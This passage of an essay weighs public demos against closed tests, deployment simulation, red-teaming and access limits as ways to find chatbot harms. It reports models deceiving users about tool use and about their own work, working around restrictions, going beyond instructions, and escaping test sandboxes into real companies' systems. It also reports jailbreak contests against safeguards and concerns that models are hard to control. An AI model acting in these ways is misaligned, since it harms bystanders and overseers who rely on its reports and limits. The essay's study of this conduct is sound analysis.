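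Filtering the public's ratings helped less than paying workers for better ones. A model trained on the public's ratings correctly distinguished good messages from bad 80.7 percent of the time, and filtering raised this to 82 percent. A model trained on the paid workers' ratings reached 88.8 percent with about a quarter as many ratings, and adding the filtered public ratings raised this only to 89.2 percent. The public mainly contributed the conversations, and paid workers were better at judging them.

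The new chatbot seems to have been safer. In a test on 213 conversations, workers judged 0.4 percent of its replies inappropriate, down from 1.3 percent for the old one. Visitors to the demo flagged 0.07 percent of its messages as inappropriate, down from 0.15 percent. The demo comparison adds little evidence because it is based on 957 conversations, which at the demo's usual length would contain about a dozen flagged messages. The workers' test is more convincing, but it used only conversations that were harmless up to the reply being judged, so it doesn't show how the chatbot responds to hostile users.

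For hostile users, the evidence comes from experiments on a smaller version of the chatbot, with 3 billion weights. Training it on good and bad replies didn't help. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies went from 64 to 60 percent. Teaching the model to change the subject in situations like those where it had failed in the demo, while discouraging it from doing so in harmless ones, raised that share above 99 percent. The filter that judged these replies was trained on data from the demo, so this check is less independent than the workers' votes.

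Meta also retrained that filter, and its score for catching unsafe messages from the demo rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. But the old filter had been running during the demo, so the unsafe replies in the data were ones it had already missed, and it was bound to do badly on them. On an older collection of hostile messages, the new filter scored 79, compared with 86 for the old one. Still, harm-testing is meant to help developers fix the kind of failures that real users found here.

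BlenderBot 3x provides good evidence for the first premise and a little for the second. Xu and colleagues tried adding other public collections of conversations to the training data and saw no improvement, which suggests that existing data could not have replaced the demo. But they did not compare the demo with a closed test in which a few thousand invited people talked to the chatbot, with paid workers reading the conversations. Such a test would probably have missed the hostile conversations unless Meta had also paid some participants to be hostile.

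### Replaying old conversations to a new model

Deployment simulation gives a developer some of the benefits of public use without a new public. The developer replays stored user conversations to an unreleased model and checks its new replies for misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

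1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automatic audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer has not seen before.
4. For each known kind of misbehaviour, another model counts how many of the replies show it. That rate is the forecast.
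5. If the developer releases the model, it repeats the count on real conversations and compares the result with the forecast.

Nobody outside the company reads the replies in the simulation, so for an ordinary chatbot the exposure is zero until the release.

OpenAI tried the simulation method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in its GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about using tools such as a web browser. For comparison, it used hard test prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In comparable cases where a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, and the hard prompts 54 percent.

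That is a large difference, but it comes from only 13 cases. The simulation got 12 right and the hard prompts got 7. If smaller changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the hard prompts got 16. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model produced any in response to those prompts, so they could not show whether it was becoming more common. It did occur in real use, in up to about 5 of every 100,000 replies. A set of prompts built from past failures can therefore miss a problem that occurs in ordinary conversations.

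The method also partly addresses the concern that models behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all conventional tests.

### Where the simulation went wrong

The forecasts of how often each misbehaviour would occur were uneven, as five of the 20 for GPT-5.4 show. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies, from Williams and colleagues.

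| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulated and real products, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced their largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They may be right, but they learned of the error only by releasing the model.

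Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release, the audit picked out the behaviour. Visitors to a public demo would rarely have reported this silent failure, because the answer looks the same to them whether or not the model did the search. One success in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour, does not prove that the audit would catch the next unexpected behaviour.

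A more damaging comparison is with the simplest forecast, which is that each misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation came closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. The simulation is still worth running, because a developer who assumes that nothing changes will get no warning of a dangerous new model. But when a new model resembles the last one, the simulation may add little to the records the developer already has.

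The timing of the forecasts is also a reason for some caution. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The original forecasts did not beat the hard prompts by a statistically convincing margin.

### The method still needs an earlier public

Deployment simulation replays past conversations, so a company about to open its first chatbot has no records to use and cannot show this way that a public demo is unnecessary. Records also go out of date, because when a new model can do things the old one could not, people will ask for things they never asked for before.

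Developers and outside researchers who have no users of their own can run a rougher version of this test on published conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a collection that researchers made in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish the conversations. With 100,000 of these conversations for each model, the simulation predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent OpenAI conversations.

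WildChat came from something very like a public demo, and Meta's BlenderBot data came from an actual one. Public use was necessary at some point, but it may not be for each new model. A demo can spare later users some of the same exposure if its developer publishes the conversations, but otherwise it helps only the developer.

Some developers test on simulated users instead. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil, tests a customer-service chatbot on simulated customers, language models playing people with a problem such as a missing card. Unlike a stored conversation, a simulated customer can respond to what the new chatbot says. Across four versions of the chatbot, scores from the simulation rose and fell largely in line with scores from real conversations. Nubank used more than 16,000 simulated conversations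 to choose a replacement model, then tried that model on real customers.

The approach suits a bank because most of its customers want one of a few things, and the researchers used real conversations to set up the simulator. Some of the paper's writers work for the company that makes the simulator. The researchers' procedure leaves small or ambiguous differences to live experiments, so testing on synthetic customers exposed real customers to fewer bad versions but did not replace the final test.

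### Staff as the first users

A developer can also learn from real use by its own employees. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the internal failures it reported in July 2026, in which a model designed to work alone for long periods sometimes worked around its restrictions instead of stopping to ask. After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from what it had seen and changed the training. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even if each step looks harmless.

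Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the following weeks, but that is a fairly short period, and the company was assessing its own safeguards.

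Because the users were staff, OpenAI could watch them closely and stop the test at once. Staff at an AI company are good stand-ins for many of the eventual customers of a model that does long technical tasks, but much worse ones for a lonely teenager or someone who wants medical advice and doesn't know the chatbot may be making it up.

### Recruited testers

Public contests widen the group of testers without releasing the model to people who only want to use it. In August 2023, several leading developers let visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference, try to make their models misbehave. About 2,200 people took part and held more than 17,000 conversations. The organisers hoped to involve people whom the developers' own red teams leave out.

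Contests can show what a determined person can make a model do, but they give little evidence of how often other people will see the same failure, because contestants win points for provoking it. Some contestants also have little experience with language models, and a participant in a later community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, found it too advanced for most of the people there. Choosing testers for what they know can work better. In January 2024, a group of election experts tested five leading models on questions about voting. Asking more members of the public would have been a poor substitute, because an ordinary voter might not have noticed a wrong answer about a polling place.

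The best case for opening a test to everyone comes from Anthropic. In February 2025 the company invited the public to try to get past its new safeguards against a narrow set of dangerous requests. Over one week, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them used a single approach that worked on every level. In an earlier contest that people had to apply to join, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months, and none found such an approach.

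Participants in the open challenge thus found in a week what closed testers had missed in two months. But the closed testers faced an earlier, stricter version of the safeguards, which also refused many harmless requests, so it was probably harder to beat. The result still suggests that having many attackers is useful when a single success matters. The public challenge was an unusual demo, since its visitors had come to attack the model.

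Outside assessors can examine a model in more depth than public users can, but there are fewer of them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. The four organisations that began working inside OpenAI in November also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

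Assessors with this kind of access can read internal records and question staff, so they can look for failures that no visitor to a website could detect. They also reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a company decides whether its own tests are good enough. But a handful of specialists can't use a model in as many different ways as a million users would. Both arrangements are too new to judge by their findings.

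### A release that closed tests stopped

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models shows that closed tests can change a company's plans. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the first of these models, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" abilities in computer security. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even its own staff from using the model.

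Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due out in October, but OpenAI cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

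A public demo would have been a bad way to discover GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, because people who believe a model's false account of its work tend not to complain. The closed tests gave a more useful warning, and did so before any customer relied on the model. But this case doesn't show how many dangerous models closed tests miss. Nobody can now check how often Astra would have deceived people in ordinary use, because customers never used it.

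### Closed tests can harm outsiders too

The second premise compares harms, and several incidents in 2026 showed that closed tests can do harm too. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the company that had once hosted GPT-4chan. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

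The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

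In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had meanwhile reported an incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

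The people affected by these tests were bystanders. The companies whose systems the models entered did not know a test was taking place, whereas visitors to BlenderBot 3 had at least chosen to talk to a chatbot and read a warning. In that respect, some closed tests have been worse than a public demo of a rude chatbot.

Even so, the incidents are a weak argument for testing on the public. The models could act on computer systems, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. A chatbot that only writes text to a tester has no comparable way to reach outsiders. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. A public demo, however, exposes outsiders to the model by design.

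Developers can also simulate the outside world. When Williams and colleagues applied deployment simulation to about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, they had another language model simulate the responses of real computer systems. When that model had enough information about the original task, a model asked to pick out the real version did no better than chance. The unreleased model could then misbehave without affecting real systems.

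The incidents also exposed a gap in the closed tests. Anthropic first described them as mainly an operational failure, in which the models reasonably believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because no test had mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. The company has since added such tests. When it recreated one of the situations, the model from the most worrying incident took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic learned more from a realistic accident than from its planned audits, which supports the first premise, but once it knew what to look for, it could study the problem in private.

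### Which failures still need the public?

A developer with good records no longer needs a public demo to estimate roughly how often its next chatbot will insult people. Red-teaming can show how much worse the chatbot gets when users are hostile, while staff and outside assessors can look for deception. So the second premise is false for many of the failures that made the early demos notorious, at least when a company that already has users tests a new version of a familiar product.

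The case for a public demo is more plausible for uses that nobody has thought of. Old conversations cannot show what people will do with a new ability, and instructed testers will mostly test for what their employers already suspect. A private beta can reveal many of these uses while exposing fewer people, but it may miss uses by people who would never apply to join.

Real misuse is also hard to stage, because a red team can imitate a fraudster's requests but doesn't have the fraudster's victims or months of practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it used these cases to strengthen its safeguards. They came from products in general use, where a company can watch an account over time. A demo that lets strangers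 come and go would give the company less evidence about each user.

Some harms build up slowly. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance about three times as often as the simulation had forecast, and the simulation covered only one reply at a time. Simulating a few more replies showed no clear benefit, but that is still far fewer than a user would see in months of daily conversation. Tests can miss even a broad change in how a chatbot treats people, as they did with the excessive flattery in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update. Long studies with volunteers could find some of these problems, but they would be slow and might not attract the people most at risk.

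Finally, some failures are too rare for the other methods to find reliably. OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Red-teaming can find a rare failure if the testers guess where to look, but otherwise the failure may not happen until a very large number of people use the model.

A short public demo is poorly suited to finding most of these problems. BlenderBot's visitors failed to flag about nine in ten of the messages that paid readers found inappropriate, and they would presumably have done worse at spotting growing dependence or a well-disguised fraud. Unexpected uses are the main exception, because a developer can see them by reading what visitors type, even if nobody complains. To find the other failures, a developer needs long, closely monitored public use, which is much closer to running a product than to opening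 a demo.

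## How much depends on who can use the model?

A developer can open a model to its own staff, to the general public, or to several groups in between. The choice affects how many people see the bad replies, whether the developer can watch what happens, and whether it can reverse the decision.

### From staff to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a scale that runs from systems only the developer can use to systems anyone can download in full. Outsiders can examine more open systems more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over the risks. For harm testing, it helps to sort the levels by who the users are.

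| Who can use the model | People exposed | What the developer can observe | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employees, and outsiders if the model can act on other systems | Nearly everything | All access, at once |
| Chosen testers | The testers | Their conversations and reports | All access |
| Approved researchers | The researchers, and anyone to whom they pass a copy | Use of a hosted model, but little use of a downloaded one | Hosted access, but not copies |
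| Visitors to a public demo | The visitors and bystanders | Conversations, but little about who the visitors are | The whole demo |
| Paying customers | Customers, their own customers and bystanders | Text going in and out, and each account's history | An account, an ability or the whole service |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Anyone | Downloads, and whatever people choose to report | Only the developer's own download page |

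The rows are ordered roughly from narrow to wide access, but the developer's control does not fall steadily from one row to the next. A developer can shut down a demo with a million visitors, but it can't take back weights that fifty researchers have downloaded. Solaiman therefore separates the question of who gets access from whether they use the model on the developer's machines or receive a copy.

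Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explained why it matters whether users get their own copy of a model. A trained model is both a file that people can share and a tool that they can use. A web page lets people use the tool without giving them the file, so the developer can set rules, watch for violations, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. In 2021 it was keen to stop customers from building open-ended chatbots with the model, although it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2022.

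Withholding part of the code is a poor substitute for restricting who can use a model. Researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, published its weights without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could run the full chatbot and get the same offensive replies.

Narrow access has a different weakness in that the developer usually picks the testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the worry that testers could lose early access if they share unflattering outputs. It proposes that a neutral board choose the testers, which could also bring in people the developer would not have thought of.

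### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI deliberately moved GPT-2 through several of these levels. On 14 February 2019 it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. In May it released a version with 355 million and began sharing the two larger ones with partners. It released a version with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI published the weights at every step, so this was a staged release rather than a public demo.

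OpenAI based its decision in May largely on its belief that many groups could already train a model about as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. It had also been pleased by the uses people found for the smallest version. The company published hundreds of thousands of sample texts from all four versions so that outsiders could study the output of models they could not run.

By August OpenAI had better evidence from partners at Cornell University, who found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious, but it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It planned to publish the full model within months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter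 version changed its mind. That plan is closer to a stopping rule than anything announced for Delphi, BlenderBot 3 or Galactica, though OpenAI did not say how much misuse would be enough to stop the release.

Researchers at Cornell then asked readers to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's partners at the universities of Oregon and Texas studied the model's biases and how easily a program could detect its text.

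OpenAI described the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) and judged both the staging and the partnerships worth repeating. The case for the partnerships is stronger, because most of the useful findings came from closed tests. Cornell could have compared the four sizes even if OpenAI had released none of them publicly. The public releases mainly led to useful tools for completing code and correcting grammar, and produced no strong evidence of misuse.

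The lack of evidence of misuse is not very reassuring, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. To notice misuse of a model running on strangers' computers, the company would have to recognise the model's text elsewhere. Its detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. If one text in a hundred on a website came from GPT-2, and a detector judged 95 percent of both human and machine texts correctly, people would have written about five in six of the texts it flagged.

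Releasing small versions first was also a crude precaution. Shevlane pointed out that the small versions were worse at most tasks, including useful ones, and did not count GPT-2's release as structured access. Public use of a small version can fail to reveal abilities that appear abruptly in a larger one. The credibility of GPT-2's text happened to rise fairly gradually with size, but OpenAI knew this only because its partners had tested the large versions.

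### Was the caution publicity?

Many researchers thought at the time that the danger was a pretext. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the partial release an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics in the field as largely negative. One complaint was that OpenAI's only reason to keep the model to itself was to generate media hype.

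The best evidence for the charge is that OpenAI let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, while academics got only the smallest version. The EFF blamed this for headlines about a robot apocalypse. OpenAI had a respectable reason to want coverage, since it thought the public needed to become more sceptical of text online. But independent academics with access to the full model would have been better able than journalists to tell the public how good it was.

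Other critics doubted that the caution worked, whatever its motive. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia said withholding GPT-2 hurt students and researchers with few resources but did little to stop malicious people from reproducing it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model. Cohen thought withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the model was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, but thought it might set a helpful precedent.

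Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the release on similar grounds. He said the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. This is a good defence because it holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. It also excuses some of the publicity, since people can't follow a precedent they haven't heard of. But it justifies the release as an experiment in how to publish research, not as a test of how the model causes harm, which the testing defence requires.

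### Llama and the copies nobody could recall

When Meta released Llama on 24 February 2023, people had to apply for access. A week later, according to VentureBeat, somebody leaked the weights by posting a download link on 4chan.

Something similar had happened to Stability AI in 2022. It offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman calls choosing who may download a model an unreliable technical safeguard, though it still creates some barrier. Even if nearly everyone is trustworthy, a leak can be likely when many people have copies. If a thousand researchers each independently have a one in a thousand chance of passing on a copy, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

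Meta required people to request access to Llama through a form, so the release was narrower than Galactica's public demo, but it was harder to undo. Meta could shut down Galactica after three days of complaints, but it had no way to shut down the leaked copies of Llama. Similarly, GPT-4chan had been downloaded more than 1,400 times when Hugging Face removed it, and Hugging Face could not shut down those copies.

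Releasing a model's weights therefore makes it harder to justify the release as a test for harm. The developer can't estimate how often the model fails, because it doesn't see the replies, harmful or harmless. If somebody reports a failure, the developer can correct its next model and ask people to update, but the people most likely to abuse the old version have the least reason to comply.

Having a model's weights does help outside testers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that a hosted model can change without notice, while someone who runs a local copy keeps the same version and can repeat a test exactly. A website may also add content filters that give testers a false impression of the model itself. Some research on a model's inner workings requires the weights. Shevlane explained in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that scientists share models so that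 others can check that the models work as described. When a developer withholds the weights, outsiders can check less of what it says about its model.

Shevlane suggested a way to get some of these benefits without giving out copies. An outside researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. This would help with planned research but would be clumsy for somebody exploring a hunch. It would also leave the developer in charge, a common objection to hosted access. Shevlane answered that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the model freely but gives them no say over how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead of the developer.

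Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the processors needed for the largest version of Llama 3.1 would cost at least $200,000, while some small versions of DeepSeek-R1 would run on a personal computer. The cost of hardware limits exposure at first, but somebody with enough hardware can put the model on a website for everyone else. Publishing weights may still be right for research or competition, but it is hard to defend as a test whose failures the developer will find and fix.

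### The marginal-risk argument

People often defend releasing a model by saying that others could do the same harm without it. According to this marginal-risk argument, critics should count only the harm a new model adds to what people would have done with existing ones. Yannic Kilcher used it to defend GPT-4chan. He conceded that the release made it somewhat easier to build a hateful bot, but doubted that the effect was significant, because GPT-2 and GPT-J were already available. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2019, when it pointed to what other groups could train and noted that the full GPT-2 produced only slightly more credible text than smaller versions.

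Withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available, but that judgment depends heavily on which models are compared. Andrey Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that GPT-4chan was ready to produce hate speech, whereas someone starting from GPT-J would have had to train it further. Kilcher's project had taken roughly three months. Comparing a downloadable model with a hosted one of the same ability would also be misleading, because the hosted model's developer can watch for misuse and close accounts.

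Critics also reply that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten releases in a row each increase the amount of abusive text online by 5 percent. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but together they have increased the amount by 63 percent. Staged release can make this worse, because each release makes the next one look less harmful. OpenAI was reassured that the full GPT-2 scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the 774-million-parameter version, but it scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, which had been the largest available until August.

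Small benefits accumulate too, so this reply does not prove that the total effect is bad. It means somebody should compare the total harms and benefits, but a single developer has little reason to do so.

The marginal-risk argument works best for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a racist bot may well find another one. But a visitor who came to BlenderBot 3 to chat would not have gone elsewhere looking for an anti-Semitic remark. The existence of other bad chatbots excuses that remark only if the visitor would otherwise have been talking to one of them.

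A developer who argues that a demo adds little harm because similar models are already in use will also find it harder to justify the demo as a test. The more the model resembles those already in use, the less anyone is likely to learn from testing it on the public.

### More testers, and more people to harm

Wider access helps find failures, especially when it brings in people who know things the developer does not. Scientists spotted Galactica's invented references within days because they knew the literature. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer who selects outsiders from a few priority fields may miss contributions that nobody foresaw.

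A developer that already has many users may learn more from a few hundred people who use the model for new purposes than from another million who use it for the old ones. Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000. The chance that it occurs at least once is about 10 percent in 1,000 conversations, 63 percent in 10,000, and over 99.9 percent in 100,000. Going from 100,000 conversations to a million adds almost nothing to that chance, but raises the expected number of people who encounter the failure from 10 to 100. Rarer failures take more conversations to appear, and the developer may not notice a failure when it occurs.

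New kinds of users bring new risks. If a chatbot works in more languages, more people can use it and report its mistakes, but more attackers can use it too, and the developer may have few staff who can read what either group writes. A simple web page lets people without technical skills use the model, which makes its users more varied but also lets in children and less skilled criminals. Age limits keep out some children, but the checks vary in reliability and may require everyone to hand over personal data.

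Limits on access protect bystanders less than users, because bystanders are not the ones seeking access. Solaiman and colleagues cite apps, built on image generators, that people have used to make sexual images of others without their consent. Minors have been among both the users and the victims. An age check might have stopped some underage users, but it would not have protected a child whose picture an adult uploaded.

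### Fable and Mythos

By 2026 developers were also giving different people different abilities from the same model. Anthropic had strictly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview since early April, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. In June it released two successors, which share one base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 dropped the restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and went only to a small group of partners. Anthropic kept the split when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Fable is open to everyone, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

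Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra broadly but at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

A developer can give the public a strong model for ordinary work and study the dangerous abilities with a smaller group of known users. This is much more precise than what OpenAI did with GPT-2. It is close to the structured access that Shevlane described in 2022, and it depends on the developer keeping the weights private.

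It also depends on the safeguards, which are all that separates an ordinary Fable user from the abilities reserved for Mythos. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, four people got past every level of an earlier set of safeguards. Because Anthropic controls the model, it can at least fix a weakness for everyone once it learns of it, and it can correct excessive caution in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a change to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced the number of harmless requests they blocked. Public use is a good way to find that kind of mistake because people notice at once when a model refuses to help them.

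The speed of the change is harder to judge. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after considering all existing safeguards insufficient. This could be explained by better safeguards or by the wish for customers, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

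Developers keep some models for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff used both models heavily for coding, generating data, and tasks that a model carries out on its own. Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models without intending to release them.

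A dispute over this practice became public on 24 November, when Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

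The case for internal use rests partly on the close supervision that makes staff useful as first testers. Criminals also can't ask the model for help unless they steal it or get into the company. Anthropic's reply is still correct, because a model that staff use heavily can affect people outside the company. Its code may end up in products. If the data it generates is used to train other models, its faults could reach the public even if no one outside uses it. A model that can act on computer systems may also reach outsiders by accident, as happened in several tests in 2026.

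Internal use also means that fewer outsiders can check the company's account of its models, and that only the company benefits from the most capable ones. Solaiman warned in 2023 about this concentration of power in a few large developers. Outside assessors can help check the company's account, but they don't reduce that concentration.

None of this justifies a public demo. If a company can't reliably keep a model within its limits when only employees use it, it is unlikely to do better with the public. It can also study that problem without public users, because the problem mostly concerns how the model behaves while doing tasks. If a model is too dangerous even for staff to use, changing who has access won't help, and the company has to fix the model or stop using it.

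## How much depends on how fast failures are noticed and fixed?

Limiting access to a model reduces the number of people who can encounter a failure. Noticing and fixing failures quickly also limits harm, so a developer who fixes everything within an hour can defend a much wider release than one who takes a month. The following arithmetic shows how far this defence can go, using illustrative figures that do not describe any real model.

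### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a model gives a particular kind of harmful reply in a fraction p of its messages, and each message is independent of the others. The chance that one message is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n messages are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure in n messages is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

OpenAI expects to measure behaviours as rare as about one in 200,000 by replaying conversations. A closed test of 10,000 messages has about a 5 percent chance of revealing a failure that rare. A demo of 260,000 messages, the number on which Meta had feedback within days of opening BlenderBot 3, has about a 73 percent chance. In OpenAI's example of a rarer failure, which occurs once in ten million conversations, even a sample of a million has only about a 10 percent chance of including it.

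A small test that finds no failures is also weak evidence. If 10,000 messages contain no failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, a limit sixty times the rate in this example.

A closed test can do better if it measures how close the model came to failing. Some questions are much more likely than others to draw a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability, P, for each test question, even if the model refuses nearly every time. They convert P to a score, −log(−log P), which rises with P. Among the highest-scoring questions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score increases. Jones, Tong and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to predict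 the highest score in a much larger set.

The researchers tested their forecasts on questions that a language model had written to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

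The method weakens the argument that only a large public release can reveal a rare failure. But it works only if the developer knows which behaviour to look for and the test questions resemble the ones people will ask.

### From the first failure to the fix

Exposure, the number of harmful outputs that reach people before the fix, has two parts. The first builds up before anyone reports a problem. If users report a fraction d of harmful outputs, an average of about 1/d harmful outputs occur up to and including the first one reported. If users report one in ten, the average is ten, and heavier traffic only means that the service reaches that number sooner.

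The second part builds up while the developer works on a fix, and equals p × messages per day × days to fix. The table is based on the assumptions that p is one in 200,000, that users report one harmful output in ten, and that a fix takes three days.

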